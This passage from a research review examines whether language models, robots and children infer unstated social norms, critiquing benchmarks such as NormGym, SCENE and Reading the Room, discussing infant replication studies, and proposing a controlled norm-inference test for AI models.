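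Joint success understates this problem. A newcomer that avoids half of the café for no reason can still get full marks by finishing its errands without a breach. An agent that obeyed several imaginary rules in an office might be a nuisance to work with.

A model could also do well by copying everything the other characters do, without working out which part matters. Li and colleagues tested this with eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score. They gave all the other characters an extra habit unrelated to the norm, such as pausing after every step or always using the same exit. Nobody received a red cross for ignoring the habit.

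GPT-5.6 Sol kept its perfect score on six of the eight norms and never mistook the habit for the norm. It did worse on the other two, which prohibited a particular door. On one of them, it took the pauses as a sign of rules about queueing and giving way, and missed the rule about the door. So simple copying doesn't explain most of its successes. But the researchers chose norms it had already mastered, so the test shows less about how an irrelevant habit affects a model that is still struggling to find the rule.

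### Training a small model

Li and colleagues then tried to teach the skill to Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model. They trained it on 33 norms with four kinds of exercise and tested it on 17 other norms from the same families. In the first exercise, the model read a record of what had happened and picked the true norm from a list. In the second, it chose a move that complied with the norm. In the third, it judged whether another character's move broke the norm. The fourth combined the second and third.

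| Training exercise | Joint success on new norms | Errands completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 23.5% |
| Judging others' moves | 0% | 23.5% |
| Choosing a permitted move | 2.0% | 43.1% |
| Picking the norm from a list | 3.9% | 33.3% |
| Choosing and judging | 13.7% | 44.1% |

In the exercises, training raised the model's accuracy at judging other characters' moves from 53.4% to 79.9% on norms it had not seen. Most of this improvement disappeared when the model had to discover a norm while running errands. The best result there was only 7 successes in 51 episodes (13.7%). The trained model also completed more errands, so part of the gain may come from better navigation.

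Training also did little to help the model learn from other characters. Its guesses still barely changed after it saw them comply or receive sanctions. The model may have been too small to do much better, and the researchers did not try the same training on a large one. The new norms also differed only slightly from the old ones, involving, for example, a different door or a queue that bends the other way, so even a much better score would not have shown that the model could learn norms of every kind.

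### Hidden norms in a group chat

Results are more favorable in a test from the company Humalike. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) places a model in a group chat with three or four other participants, all played by another language model, Gemini 3 Flash. The group follows an unstated norm, such as answering bad news with dark humor instead of sympathy. The model can send a message, react with an emoji or do nothing. Unlike in NormGym, its instructions don't mention a norm, so it has to notice that there is one.

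If the model breaks the norm, the others respond in one of six ways, such as openly rebuking it, mocking it or ignoring the message. The 14 norms come in opposing pairs. For example, one group expects an emoji in response to something useful, while another considers an emoji dismissive and expects a written reply. A model that always behaves the same way will therefore fail in one of the two groups.

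Each of the six models took part in 1,000 chats of up to eight rounds. The first measure was how often a model backed down after a sanction, for instance by apologizing or changing its tone. Claude Opus 4.7 did so 84.3% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 79.7%. The four open models ranged from 57.6% to 71.9%. Models backed down more often after open rebukes (80.4%) than after mockery (61.4%).

The second measure concerned learning from others. For every chat in which the model broke the norm at least once, Jacniacki and Bilski counted how often the others had demonstrated the norm before the first breach, and calculated what share of the model's later actions were also breaches. The correlation between the two was −0.33 for Claude Opus 4.7, −0.24 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and close to zero for the other four models. A negative correlation means that a model went on to break the norm less in chats where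 it had seen more demonstrations.

Both measures have problems. The first can be too generous, as a sample chat shows. A group of engineers prefers very short answers, and Claude Opus 4.7 gives a long one. A colleague doesn't respond to it and says she will run some tests. Claude then writes one sentence about the cause of the bug. The grading model, also Gemini 3 Flash, counted the colleague's message as a sanction and Claude's as a repair, although both might just have been continuing their work. Jacniacki and Bilski don't report how often models change their style when nobody has sanctioned them, so we can't tell how many of the repairs are coincidences.

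The correlation could arise without any learning. If a group's norm suits a model's usual style, the model will tend to break the norm late, after many demonstrations, and rarely again, whereas it will tend to break a norm that goes against its style early and often. The models do have strong stylistic habits. On average, they complied 99.3% of the time when the group used informal address, but only 64.3% when the group expected formal address. However, the open models had similar habits and showed no correlation, which suggests the two stronger models were learning something from the other participants.

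### Why the chat results look better

Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro appear to learn from other participants in SCENE, while the models in NormGym, including the newer Claude Opus 5, learned little from watching. The most important difference is probably that the norms in SCENE are familiar. Short answers, formal address and dark humor all appear in many conversations in the training text, so a model only has to recognize which convention the group uses. It can't do that with an unfamiliar NormGym norm, such as a rule that a queue must form a staircase.

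The medium also favors the models, which learned from text. Continuing a conversation in the style of its earlier messages is close to what their original training rewards. A model can also reread the full chat to see how the others behaved and what happened to someone who broke the norm. In NormGym, a model has to work this out from pictures and positions, and it soon loses most of the evidence about others from memory.

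SCENE compares whole chats to see whether more demonstrations go with fewer breaches, while NormGym tracks whether a model's written guess about the rule improves after each event. A model could adapt its tone to a group without being able to state the group's rule, and NormGym's measure of belief would not detect this adaptation. A model could also revise its written guess without changing its behavior.

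Researchers could test which of these differences matters most by putting an arbitrary norm into a group chat, such as a rule that nobody may use a question mark after the first person has said goodbye. If strong models learned the rule from watching others, their trouble in NormGym would probably be due to the pictures and the limited memory. If they learned it only after somebody rebuked them, their better results in SCENE would be mainly due to already knowing the conventions.

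## Whether language models copy selectively

A newcomer to a group has to learn its rules without adopting every member's habits. In an October 2026 experiment, the systems that followed a hidden rule best also copied the largest number of irrelevant habits, and they did worse when copying became expensive. The researchers concluded that language models imitate behavior without working out which parts of it are norms. The experiment shows that some systems copy too much, but it is weak evidence that language models in general can't tell a rule from a habit.

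### The test that the child studies suggest

Suppose everyone in the host's family taps the doorframe when they come in, and the grandfather also recites a poem. A visitor who understands the house rule should tap but skip the poem, especially if reciting it would make everybody late for dinner.

Children have passed parts of this test, since they copy less when most demonstrators skip a step or when the step does damage. But three-year-olds can infer a rule from a single action, so a young child in this house might well insist on the poem. A fair comparison has to test machines in the same situations as children.

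### A debate with a hidden norm

In *Reading the Room*, a small language model, Gemma-3 4B, joins two GPT-5-nano agents to answer 50 difficult multiple-choice questions, discussing each one over several rounds. The GPT-5-nano agents follow a hidden norm, and they share their reasoning with the newcomer only if its last message followed the norm too. Otherwise they reply "No response." The newcomer answers more questions correctly when it can read their reasoning, so it benefits from learning the norm. At first it only watches the other two, and it takes part more often as the questions go on.

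Most of the 48 possible norms are requirements such as including a star emoji, writing exactly three paragraphs or opening with "Great question!". Ten use invented words, such as "drendal" in place of "and". Some of these requirements are familiar, but a model could not have learned from its training text which one this group enforces.

The researchers first gave the newcomer only a memory of its last ten debates. It rarely followed the norm, even when it ran on a version of Claude Sonnet. However, the researchers hadn't mentioned a norm in its instructions. They had only told it to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others wouldn't engage, so it may not have inferred there was a rule to find.

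The researchers then added "normative modules". In these, another language model studies earlier debates and edits the newcomer's draft before the others see it. They compared four designs:

| Module | What it studies | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Messages between the established agents | Edits the draft to match their patterns, without stating a rule |
| Infer + Edit | Messages between the established agents | States a rule, then edits the draft to follow it |
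| Contrastive | The same messages, plus newcomer messages that got no useful reply | Looks for the difference, states a rule and applies it |
| Theory of Mind | Messages from the established agents and the newcomer | Estimates what each established agent believes the norm is, then states a rule and applies it |

The modules helped, but the results depended heavily on which model they used. On average across designs and norms, messages followed the norm 68.5% of the time with Gemma 4 31B, 35.8% with Qwen3 8B and 34.5% with GPT-5 Nano. Adding a symbol or a fixed phrase was much easier than using a word an exact number of times.

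Some differences had little to do with understanding rules. Qwen3 8B with Direct Edit followed the norm of opening with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but followed the equivalent norm for "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time. Both norms require the same reasoning, so the model must have been sensitive to the particular word or to the examples it saw.

### Cheap quirks and expensive ones

To test for selective copying, the researchers gave individual established agents quirks from the same list as the norms. For example, the group might require a lightning bolt while one member also tends to add a star. Leaving out the star never led to a "No response." The researchers counted how often the newcomer's messages contained any of the quirks.

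The combinations of module and model that followed the norm better also copied more quirks. Many copied quirks more often than they followed the norm. The modules that compared successful and unsuccessful messages copied somewhat fewer quirks, but copying remained a problem. In one debate, the Theory of Mind module correctly identified the lightning bolt, then wrote that every response must also include a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". It gave each a purpose, such as using the star for secondary points in lists.

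In a second experiment, the researchers limited replies to 200 words and told the newcomer and its module about the limit. They gave the established agents long-winded quirks, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or writing an alliterative sentence for each letter of the alphabet. A newcomer that copied these quirks might have no room left for its answer or for the norm.

Accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply with nearly every module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, each fell by more than 50%. The researchers conclude that the models kept copying even though it hurt their performance, and that their apparent norm learning was indiscriminate imitation.

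### How far the conclusion holds

Most of the copying probably comes from the model in the module, which infers the norm and edits the text. The small newcomer model, Gemma-3 4B, writes the drafts, so its size matters less. However, the strongest model used in the modules, Gemma 4 31B, is far from the strongest available.

A more serious problem is that Direct Edit instructs its model to make the draft consistent with the patterns in the transcripts, which include a member's quirk. Neither Direct Edit nor Infer + Edit shows its model which newcomer messages the group rejected. A model given only examples of what people do and an instruction to match them has little chance to show that it can tell a norm from a habit.

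The other two modules are a fairer test. In the Theory of Mind module, the model is instructed to look for features found in every message from the established agents, which should exclude one member's quirk. The module pools their messages without identifying the writers, but a model could still detect that some have no star, so its failure to do so counts against it. The Contrastive module has a different disadvantage. Its editing instructions prohibit special characters, but a third of the 48 norms require a symbol or an emoji.

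The sanction, "no response", also doesn't indicate whether the message lacked a symbol, lacked a word or had the wrong number of paragraphs. A newcomer could still learn from it by experimenting. If a message with a lightning bolt, a star and "velmish" gets an answer, the newcomer can leave out the star next time and see whether the others still reply. None of the modules is designed to run such experiments.

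In the first experiment, there was also no reason to risk leaving features out, because adding a star carried no penalty. Suppose the newcomer has noticed four features and thinks each is equally likely to be the norm. A message with all four will certainly get an answer, while a message with only one has a 25% chance. Copying everything is then the sensible choice, just as a visitor unsure about the poem might recite it to be safe. Caution can't explain the whole result, since the Theory of Mind module's output explicitly described all four features as required. But the copying rate alone doesn't distinguish caution from misunderstanding.

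The link between norm-following and copying is also ambiguous, because a module that rarely detects or reproduces any pattern will score low on both measures, while one that reproduces patterns well can score high on both. Many combinations copied quirks more often than they followed the norm, but this is weaker evidence against selective copying than it seems, because copying at least one of several quirks is easier than following one particular norm.

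### Whether the word limit matches the child experiments

*Reading the Room* contrasts its second experiment with the one on destructive steps, in which psychologists measured how often preschoolers copied the step. For its own experiment, the paper instead reports that accuracy and norm-following fell, and infers from this that the copying continued.

The scores could have fallen for reasons other than copying. A single required symbol is harder to spot when one agent's messages contain a sonnet, so a newcomer that copied nothing might still fail to learn the norm. It would then lose access to the others' reasoning, which would lower its accuracy too, so the two drops are not independent evidence of copying. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to count the copied quirks and also test the long quirks without a word limit. The newcomer's published instructions already ask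 for replies under 200 words. If the first experiment used the same instructions, the two experiments may have differed more in their quirks than in their word limits.

The quirks also differ from the children's useless step. Six of the ten are ways of organizing reasoning, such as numbered steps or a bulleted list. These can help with a difficult question, so a model might adopt them without treating them as rules. The sonnet is more like a visibly pointless action. The children could also see which step caused the damage, whereas a newcomer has to estimate how much of its word limit each habit will use.

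The experiment is good evidence that these models are poor at separating norms from quirks. It doesn't show that the downside of copying had no effect on the models, because the researchers did not report whether copying went up or down.

### Why GPT-5.6 Sol seemed more selective

In NormGym, GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook an irrelevant habit for the norm. This test was in one respect harder than the one in *Reading the Room*, which gave quirks to individual agents. Li and colleagues gave the habit to all the other characters, which made it look more like a rule.

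Several differences in design could explain the better result in NormGym. A red cross there follows a single move, while "No response" in the debate applies to a whole message with many features. If the other characters in NormGym pause after every step, the newcomer can keep walking and see at once that no cross appears. In the debate, an uninformative refusal may leave several explanations possible for a long time.

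The measures differ as well. A NormGym newcomer that copied the pauses could still get full marks. The result therefore shows that the model's beliefs about the norm were mostly selective, but it does not show how much the model copied.

The difference may come mostly from the model, since GPT-5.6 Sol is much stronger than the models in the debate modules. But GPT-5.6 Sol had already mastered the norms in this check, and even Claude Opus 5 invented many rules in NormGym. Running GPT-5.6 Sol in the debate modules would show how much of the difference comes from the model.

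### Robots that learn from the wrong cue

Robots can also copy too much, but often for a different reason. Engineers commonly train robots by behavioral cloning, in which a network learns to predict an expert's actions from recordings of what the expert saw and did. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes how this can fail.

Their example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking very well, so a network may learn to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, so a network that relies on the light doesn't brake. A network that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake for the pedestrian in front of the car instead, and it drives better. Causal confusion is the mistake of treating something that merely accompanies an expert's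 action as the reason for it.

The problem also appears in realistic simulations. In a driving study that de Haan and colleagues discuss, a network that was given the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one that wasn't, but averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on a common version of the problem, in which a network learns to repeat the previous action because experts usually do the same thing from one moment to the next.

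De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to experiment. They trained one network that could switch each input on or off, so that it could act on any combination of inputs. They tried some of these combinations and kept the inputs that led to good results. In two simple control tasks, this identified the right inputs within tens of attempts. They also tried asking the expert what to do in situations where different combinations led to different actions. A visitor could do much the same by skipping the poem once or asking the host about it.

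Newer robots still make such mistakes. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), researchers trained robot models on recordings that always began with two burgers on a table, one of which the operator packed before moving on. When the models later started with only one burger, they skipped it and reached for the fries, as if they had already packed one. *CofactVLA* (2026) reports that robots also ignore their instructions in favor of prominent objects or familiar layouts. To reduce the influence of the picture alone, its method compares the robot's normal processing with a version in which the instruction is hidden. This raised the success rate by 52.3 percentage points in unfamiliar real-world situations.

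### Copying the purpose of a demonstration

In *The Imitator Game*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether robots can achieve the purpose of a demonstration when they can't copy its details. A robot watches a video of a person doing a task, then has to do the task in its own scene, which may contain different objects. The table illustrates the test's four levels using the example of making tea. The success rates are averages for four models on five other tasks, after training on ten robot demonstrations of each task.

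| What the robot finds | What it can still copy | Success with real robots |
|---|---|---|
| The same tea bag in the same place | The movement | 42% |
| The same tea bag in another place | The result | 42% |
| Loose tea instead of a tea bag | The task | 39% |
| Matcha powder instead of tea | The purpose | 29% |

Without those ten demonstrations, none of the models succeeded more than 13% of the time on new tasks in simulation, or more than 29% with real robots.

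Zhou and colleagues conclude that robots have the most trouble when they must use a different kind of object to reach the same end, but the evidence is mixed. The XSkill model accounts for most of the drop at the last level, where it fell from 56% to 29%, while another model did not drop at all. In simulation, the third level was the hardest, partly because the robot also had to switch arms there.

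A failure at the last level doesn't show that a robot copied too much, since a robot could identify the purpose correctly and still drop the cup. Many attempts failed because the gripper closed too early, did not lift an object high enough or let go at the wrong moment.

Some robots also relied too little on the demonstration. When the researchers showed the model ACT a video of an unrelated task, it still completed the task that matched its own scene 30% of the time, down from 81% with the right video. It had apparently learned to recognize some tasks from the objects in front of it. Another model, Diffusion Policy, fell from 67% success to zero, so it depended much more on the video.

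### Different causes of excess copying

Children, language models and robots can all reproduce something unnecessary, but the likely causes differ. The main explanations for children's copying all depend on what a child believes or wants. Causal confusion in a robot arises when its network links a cue to an action because the two occurred together in its training recordings, and this requires no such beliefs or motives.

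Children adjust what they copy when the reason for copying changes, and they mostly leave out a useless step when someone asks them only for the result. The robots that skipped the burger could not adjust in this way, although they had clear instructions and knew the necessary movements. They would probably need different training or a correction like CofactVLA's.

The language models in the debate are harder to classify. Their original training rewards continuing the patterns in a text, which may encourage copying, and some modules included explicit instructions to copy. But the modules that also used the newcomer's own messages copied fewer quirks, so the copying depends at least partly on the evidence and instructions a model receives. This makes the models' copying more flexible than the robots' mistake. It doesn't show that they copy for the same reasons as a child, since the debate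 didn't test whether they wanted to fit in or thought that anyone else ought to use the star.

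## Whether tests built for children measure norm understanding in AI

No test designed for children has yet shown that an AI model understands norms. Most of the tests researchers have adapted for machines are about goals or beliefs rather than norms, and some rest on infant findings that larger studies have failed to reproduce. Models can also reach the right answers in ways that a child can't. The tests are still worth adapting because they include controls that most AI benchmarks lack.

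Anyone who concludes from such a test that a model understands norms has to accept four premises:

1. Children really behave as the original study reported.
2. Their behavior shows that they understand norms.
3. A model that gives the same answer has the same ability.
4. A model with this ability will use it in new situations.

The middle two are about construct validity in the strict sense, meaning whether the test measures the ability its users think it measures. But if children don't reliably behave as reported, there is nothing to compare the model with, and if the ability doesn't carry over to new situations, the score matters little.

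### Do the findings in children hold up?

In a 2007 experiment by Kiley Hamlin and colleagues, infants watched a shape with googly eyes struggle to climb a hill. Another character then pushed it up or knocked it down. *Are babies moral blank slates?* (Reinecke, 2025) recounts that 88% of the ten-month-olds and all of the six-month-olds reached for the helper afterward. Only a few dozen infants took part. Some benchmarks for machines have since included scenes of helping and hindering.

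ManyBabies, a consortium that repeats infant experiments in many laboratories at once, tested the finding with 1,018 infants in 37 labs. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports usable data from 567 of them, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. About half saw the social version, and 49.3% of that group chose the helper. In a comparison condition where the characters pushed an inanimate object, 55.9% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. The social group was large enough to put the true preference for these scenes at roughly 44% to 55%, far below 88%.

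Hamlin was the senior author of the new study, so hostility to the original result can't explain the outcome, but the change in format might. The 2007 infants saw a live puppet show, whereas the ManyBabies infants saw a video with digital characters. Using video ensured that every lab showed the same thing, but Reinecke points out that it may have changed how infants engaged with the characters. An earlier meta-analysis had found no difference between live and filmed shows, although most of its studies used live shows.

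Michael Frank, who founded the consortium, adds in *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024) that the videos may have been too fast. No matter how many infants took part, they all saw the same set of videos. Frank thinks either the original effect was a false positive or researchers don't know how to produce it reliably. Hamlin hasn't given up on the idea, and a January 2026 episode of the podcast It's Innate, *Moral kombat (with Kiley Hamlin)*, discusses a newer paper of Hamlin's in which five-day-olds preferred helping events to hindering ones. But even if the original effect is real, the hill scene is a poor test for a machine, because nobody knows which version of it infants respond to.

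Another ManyBabies project concerns theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. Its ultimate aim is to study false belief, as when someone looks for a toy where they left it because they don't know it has been moved. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) began with a simpler test. Participants watched an animated game of hide-and-seek in which the chaser either knew or didn't know where the other character was hiding. The 703 adults looked ahead to the hiding place when the chaser knew about it and showed no such preference when the chaser didn't. The 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, looked ahead to it in both cases, and more strongly when the chaser didn't know.

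Nobody predicted that result, and Zimmer, a member of the team, suggests in her doctoral thesis that the timing of the two animations may have differed in some way that mattered, or that the task was too demanding. She thinks a problem with the animations is plausible because other studies have found that toddlers notice what people know. The consortium has not yet reported a test of false belief itself, so the claim that infants track false beliefs remains neither confirmed nor refuted. The German Research Foundation's project page, *Is implicit Theory of Mind a robust cognitive phenomenon?*, describes a series of further replications to come.

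The consortium confirmed infants' preference for baby talk across 67 labs, as McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) report in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*. But three of its first four projects found either no effect or the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026) published one of those three, on abstract patterns, as *ManyBabies 3*.

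None of this directly concerns norms. The main evidence on norms comes from protests by three-year-olds, who can speak and act, so researchers don't have to interpret a glance. The effects are large and have appeared repeatedly in related experiments, but many of those experiments come from overlapping groups of researchers, and the samples are small. A study of protest as large as ManyBabies would be more useful to people who build AI tests than another benchmark based on looking times.

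Doubts about an infant finding also weaken some tests less than others. Adults agree on where someone with a false belief will look, so a model's answer can be judged right or wrong regardless of how toddlers respond. The replication failures do undermine the claim that a model lacks something every baby has.

### Few of the tests are about norms

*BABYREASONINGBENCH* (Dhole, 2026) turns 19 classic tasks from developmental psychology into multiple-choice questions on false beliefs, analogies, cause and effect, counterfactuals and several kinds of logical inference. None is about what people ought to do. The CoreCognition benchmark, introduced in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025), covers twelve abilities, from knowing that hidden objects still exist to working out what other people want. It doesn't cover norms either. The Baby Intuitions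 Benchmark is about goals, preferences and efficient action.

A perfect score on all three would therefore show that a model understands goals and perhaps beliefs. A learner of norms needs those abilities, but can't tell from someone's goal alone whether others must do the same. The hill scene doesn't test whether a learner knows this, because an infant who reaches for the helper may simply like it, and liking it doesn't set a standard that anyone could fail to meet.

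Psychologists' standard check of construct validity is to measure the same ability by several methods and see whether the results agree. Doerrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) did this for false belief with 66 two-year-olds, using anticipatory looking, looking time, pupil size and a task in which the child interacts with someone. Two of the measures did not reproduce earlier findings, the other two depended on the order in which the children saw the outcomes, and the tasks were not systematically correlated. If all four measured one ability, children who did well on one should have tended to do well on the others.

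Protest, as a measure of norm understanding, needs the same scrutiny. Researchers should also test whether a child follows the rule when alone and checks that it applies before complaining. In one "daxing" experiment, the children who copied the useless step most were no more likely to protest when a puppet left it out, so protest may not be a reliable measure by itself. An AI test that used only protest would have the same uncertainty.

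### The same answer from a model

The most obvious problem with these tests is that models have read about them. Dhole notes that books and websites discuss the Sally-Anne test at length. In this test, Sally puts an object away and leaves, Anne moves it, and the child says where Sally will look for it. Dhole had GPT-5.2 write the questions for BabyReasoningBench from brief descriptions of the tasks, then checked and edited them by hand. If a model can write the questions, answering them correctly shows little. Dhole calls the text versions of most of the tasks trivial for the strongest models.

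He built the benchmark for "baby language models", small networks whose training text resembles what children hear. He tested two, trained on about 10 million and 100 million words. They are a better comparison with children in one respect, because they have probably never met a psychology textbook. Each task had eleven questions, and four of the tasks dealt with false belief:

| False-belief task | Smaller model | Larger model |
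|---|---|---|
| Sally-Anne | 7 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| Another story about a moved object | 4 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| Mixed set of stories | 7 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| An infant looking task, rewritten as a question | 9 of 11 | 10 of 11 |

Dhole concludes that the models' grasp of beliefs is fragile and depends on the format. Each task has eleven questions, so a gap of three may also be due to chance. On a task about causal structure, the larger model fell from nine correct answers to two, which is hard to explain as either development or chance.

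The benchmark presents both the looking and spoken versions of the test entirely in language, so any difference between them must come from the wording. The last row of the table resembles a developmental result because fifteen-month-olds seemed to pass the looking version in a 2005 study, while children under four usually fail the spoken one, so the infant task should be easier. But the looking version was meant to spare infants the burden of language, and the benchmark's text version doesn't do that for models. Dhole acknowledges that the Sally-Anne task might be better with pictures or video.

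Many earlier models also failed when the wording changed. *FANToM* (2023) cites work by Tomer Ullman from the same year as evidence that language models did not reason robustly about other minds. Researchers usually show this by making a small change to a task that reverses the right answer. In the Smarties task, a child learns that a candy tube contains pencils, then says what a newcomer will think is inside. If the tube is transparent, the newcomer will think it contains pencils. A model that still answers "candy" is following the familiar version of the story.

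Li and colleagues turned such changes into a systematic method. They paired each of 45 CoreCognition items with an altered version that had the same question but the opposite correct answer. A model that answers both versions correctly probably has the concept, while one that answers only the original correctly was probably relying on a resemblance to its training data. Most models did better than chance on both kinds of item but worse than people, and almost none did equally well on the two. GPT-4o was among those that did well on the originals but worse than chance on the altered versions.

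The same method would work for norms. In both versions of a scene, everyone in a family except the daughter taps the doorframe, and the question is whether a guest should tap it too. In one version, the father tells the daughter off for forgetting, and in the other he thanks her for remembering that the paint is wet.

The full benchmark has 1,503 questions about images and videos. One of its twelve abilities is intentionality, which Li and colleagues define as seeing what others want, and another is perspective-taking, or seeing what others see. These are some of the scores:

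| | What others want | What others see |
|---|---|---|
| People | 82% | 92% |
| GPT-o1 | 88% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 43% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74% | 35% |
| InternVL3-78B | 35% | 74% |
| QVQ-72B-Preview | 31% | 83% |

The two models that did best on intentionality scored higher than people. Li and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, since the same models did badly on perspective-taking and other abilities that the researchers class as more basic. They conclude that models do well on abilities that children develop late and poorly on those they develop early.

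That conclusion depends on how they order the abilities. Following Piaget, they put intentionality in the last stage of childhood, but infants seem to connect a reach with its goal before their first birthday. If intentionality belongs among the early abilities, the best models are good at one of the earliest. The bottom two rows are also puzzling, because some strong models solve one kind of problem but not the other, while others do the reverse. These models may differ in what they learned, but so sharp a reversal could also come from how the researchers extracted and scored the answers. All of the models are from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores will probably become outdated before the method of paired items does.

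*All You Need is Sally-Anne* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025) is an April Fool's paper that presents a system called ToM and GeRRI, complete with equations. It claims the system has theory of mind because it performs like a three-year-old on the Sally-Anne and Smarties tasks, both of which most three-year-olds fail. The paper's conclusion is serious. It argues that false-belief tasks cover only a narrow part of social understanding, and that a model that is good at recognizing patterns can pass them without any structured idea of other minds. It compares this with Clever Hans, the horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's posture. The paper recommends using live, changing social situations instead of fixed stories.

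The satire criticizes a real habit. But if passing a fixed story is poor evidence that a model has an ability, failing one is also poor evidence that the model lacks it, particularly when the model may have misread a picture.

### Describing a partner and adapting to one

*Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to respond sensibly to a partner's behavior as the interaction unfolds. Most tests don't separate the two. If a partner in rock-paper-scissors always plays rock, a model has the literal ability if it predicts rock, and the functional ability if it starts playing paper.

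Riemer and colleagues found that many open models predicted a partner's behavior well but struggled to adapt to it, even when the partner followed an extremely simple strategy. They add that doing well at either doesn't imply doing well at the other. The October 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* describes this as a gap between knowing and doing, in which models' stated predictions don't consistently match their actions. Researchers have begun to build tests around this distinction, such as *EnactToM* (2026), for agents that act in a simulated environment.

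For norms, the size of this gap seems to depend on the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did very well in NormGym once the researchers had told it the norm, so the difficulty there was mostly in discovering the norm. In NormAct, models often broke rules even when the researchers had stated them. A model might also adapt to a norm it can't describe, as may have happened in SCENE's group chats. A quiz about the norm would then underrate the model.

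It would be unfair to hold only machines to this standard, because psychologists don't usually know how well a child's performance in the laboratory predicts what the child does at home. McMillan and colleagues describe a study in which infants' preference for baby talk did not predict the size of their later vocabulary, but the preference measure was so inconsistent between sessions that the result is hard to interpret. And most of the children who knew the rule about red lights said nothing when a toy figure broke it.

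### What the children's tests offer

One reason to keep developmental tests despite their problems, rather than replace them with new ones built for machines, is that a good developmental experiment compares conditions that differ in only one respect. An ordinary benchmark score gives the share of questions a model got right. In Woodward's experiment, two toys swap places, so the results show whether the viewer followed the object or the place, and therefore what kind of mistake a wrong answer is. Researchers used this kind of comparison to find that one neural network had tied an agent's preference to a location.

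Dhole makes a related point about what children's tests can distinguish. In a 1974 task by McGarrigle and Donaldson, a row of counters is disturbed either on purpose or by accident, and the child says whether the number has changed. A child who answers differently in the two cases is responding to what the adult seems to mean as well as to the counters. Few AI benchmarks would detect this sensitivity to apparent intention.

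Age norms also help because children's answers to false-belief questions change sharply between three and five. The younger children make the characteristic error of saying that Sally will look where the object really is. If a small model makes the same error and then stops making it with more training, that is more informative than a rising score. It doesn't prove that the model and the child work in the same way, but it gives researchers a specific similarity to investigate. They can also change the model's training text and try again, which they can't do with a child.

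These advantages carry over to an AI benchmark only if it reproduces the whole experiment and not just the story, because the control conditions are what make the test useful.

### Turning one experiment into a test

One good candidate for adapting to AI models is an experiment in which an adult seemed either to recognize some odd objects or to be inventing a use for them. Three-year-olds protested more at a puppet's actions when the adult had seemed to recognize the objects, although the puppet did the same thing in both cases. Nobody appears to have published a version for AI models.

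A multimodal model controls an assistant in a simulated workshop, where the assistant can speak, handle objects or do nothing. A program generates new objects for every trial, such as a ring on a rail. The ring can slide or spin, and both movements turn on a lamp, so an objection to either can't be that it doesn't work. A woman called Mara uses the ring in one of these ways, chosen at random. Then a man called Theo receives the objects and uses the ring the other way.

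The model's instructions don't mention rules, because a hint that a norm exists would give away half of the answer. Li and colleagues raised models' accuracy by more than six percentage points just by describing the concept that a question was testing. The model also has to see Mara's movements, because a written account that used phrases like "hesitated" or "knew what to do" would already contain the inference being tested.

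The control conditions do most of the work:

| Condition | What happens | If the model infers a norm |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizes | Mara picks up the ring and starts at once | It often corrects Theo |
| Invents | Mara turns the ring over, hesitates and shrugs | It corrects Theo less |
| Same action | Mara starts at once, and Theo copies her | It doesn't correct Theo |
| Stray remark | Mara says "Huh, what's that?" about a noise outside, then starts at once | It often corrects Theo |
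| Private habit | Mara starts at once, but an equally experienced colleague does it the other way and nobody minds | It rarely corrects Theo |
| Another place | Theo uses the ring in a different workshop, with different people | It corrects Theo less |

The stray remark is a paired item like those Li and colleagues used. A model that has learned to associate "Huh, what's that?" with not knowing will treat Mara as an inventor, while one that follows the scene won't. The private habit addresses a gap in the original experiment, which couldn't show whether the children thought anyone besides the adult acted this way.

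In separate trials, the researchers would ask the model what Mara will do next time. In the private-habit condition, the model should confidently predict that she will do the same thing again, but it should still not correct Theo. This is the best available check on whether the model distinguishes what people do from what they ought to do. If it corrects Theo whenever he does something it didn't predict, surprise is enough to explain its behavior.

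Developers train models to be agreeable, so a model, like a shy child, may not correct a stranger's mistake even if it notices it. Each trial should therefore begin with a warm-up in which Theo makes an obvious mistake, such as trying to cut a board with the saw upside down. If the model says nothing then, its later silence is uninformative. The model should also answer a few factual questions at the end, such as which way Mara moved the ring, so that the researchers can tell whether it missed what happened or saw it but failed to make the inference.

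With 100 trials in each condition, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 14 percentage points between two of them. These results would count in favor of norm understanding:

- The model corrects Theo clearly more often when Mara recognizes the ring than when she invents a use for it, and the stray remark makes no difference.
- Corrections become rarer when the action is only Mara's habit or when Theo is somewhere else.
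- When the model's own turn comes, it does things Mara's way, even in an unfamiliar room of the same workshop and with the other way slightly quicker.

Other patterns would count against it. Equal rates of correction in the first two conditions would suggest that the model objects to any departure from what it has seen. A drop in corrections after the stray remark would suggest that it relies on a verbal shortcut. A model that corrects Theo and then uses the quicker method itself would either have the literal ability without the functional one or be treating the rule as one that doesn't apply to an assistant. The researchers could find out which by replacing the assistant with a human-looking character.

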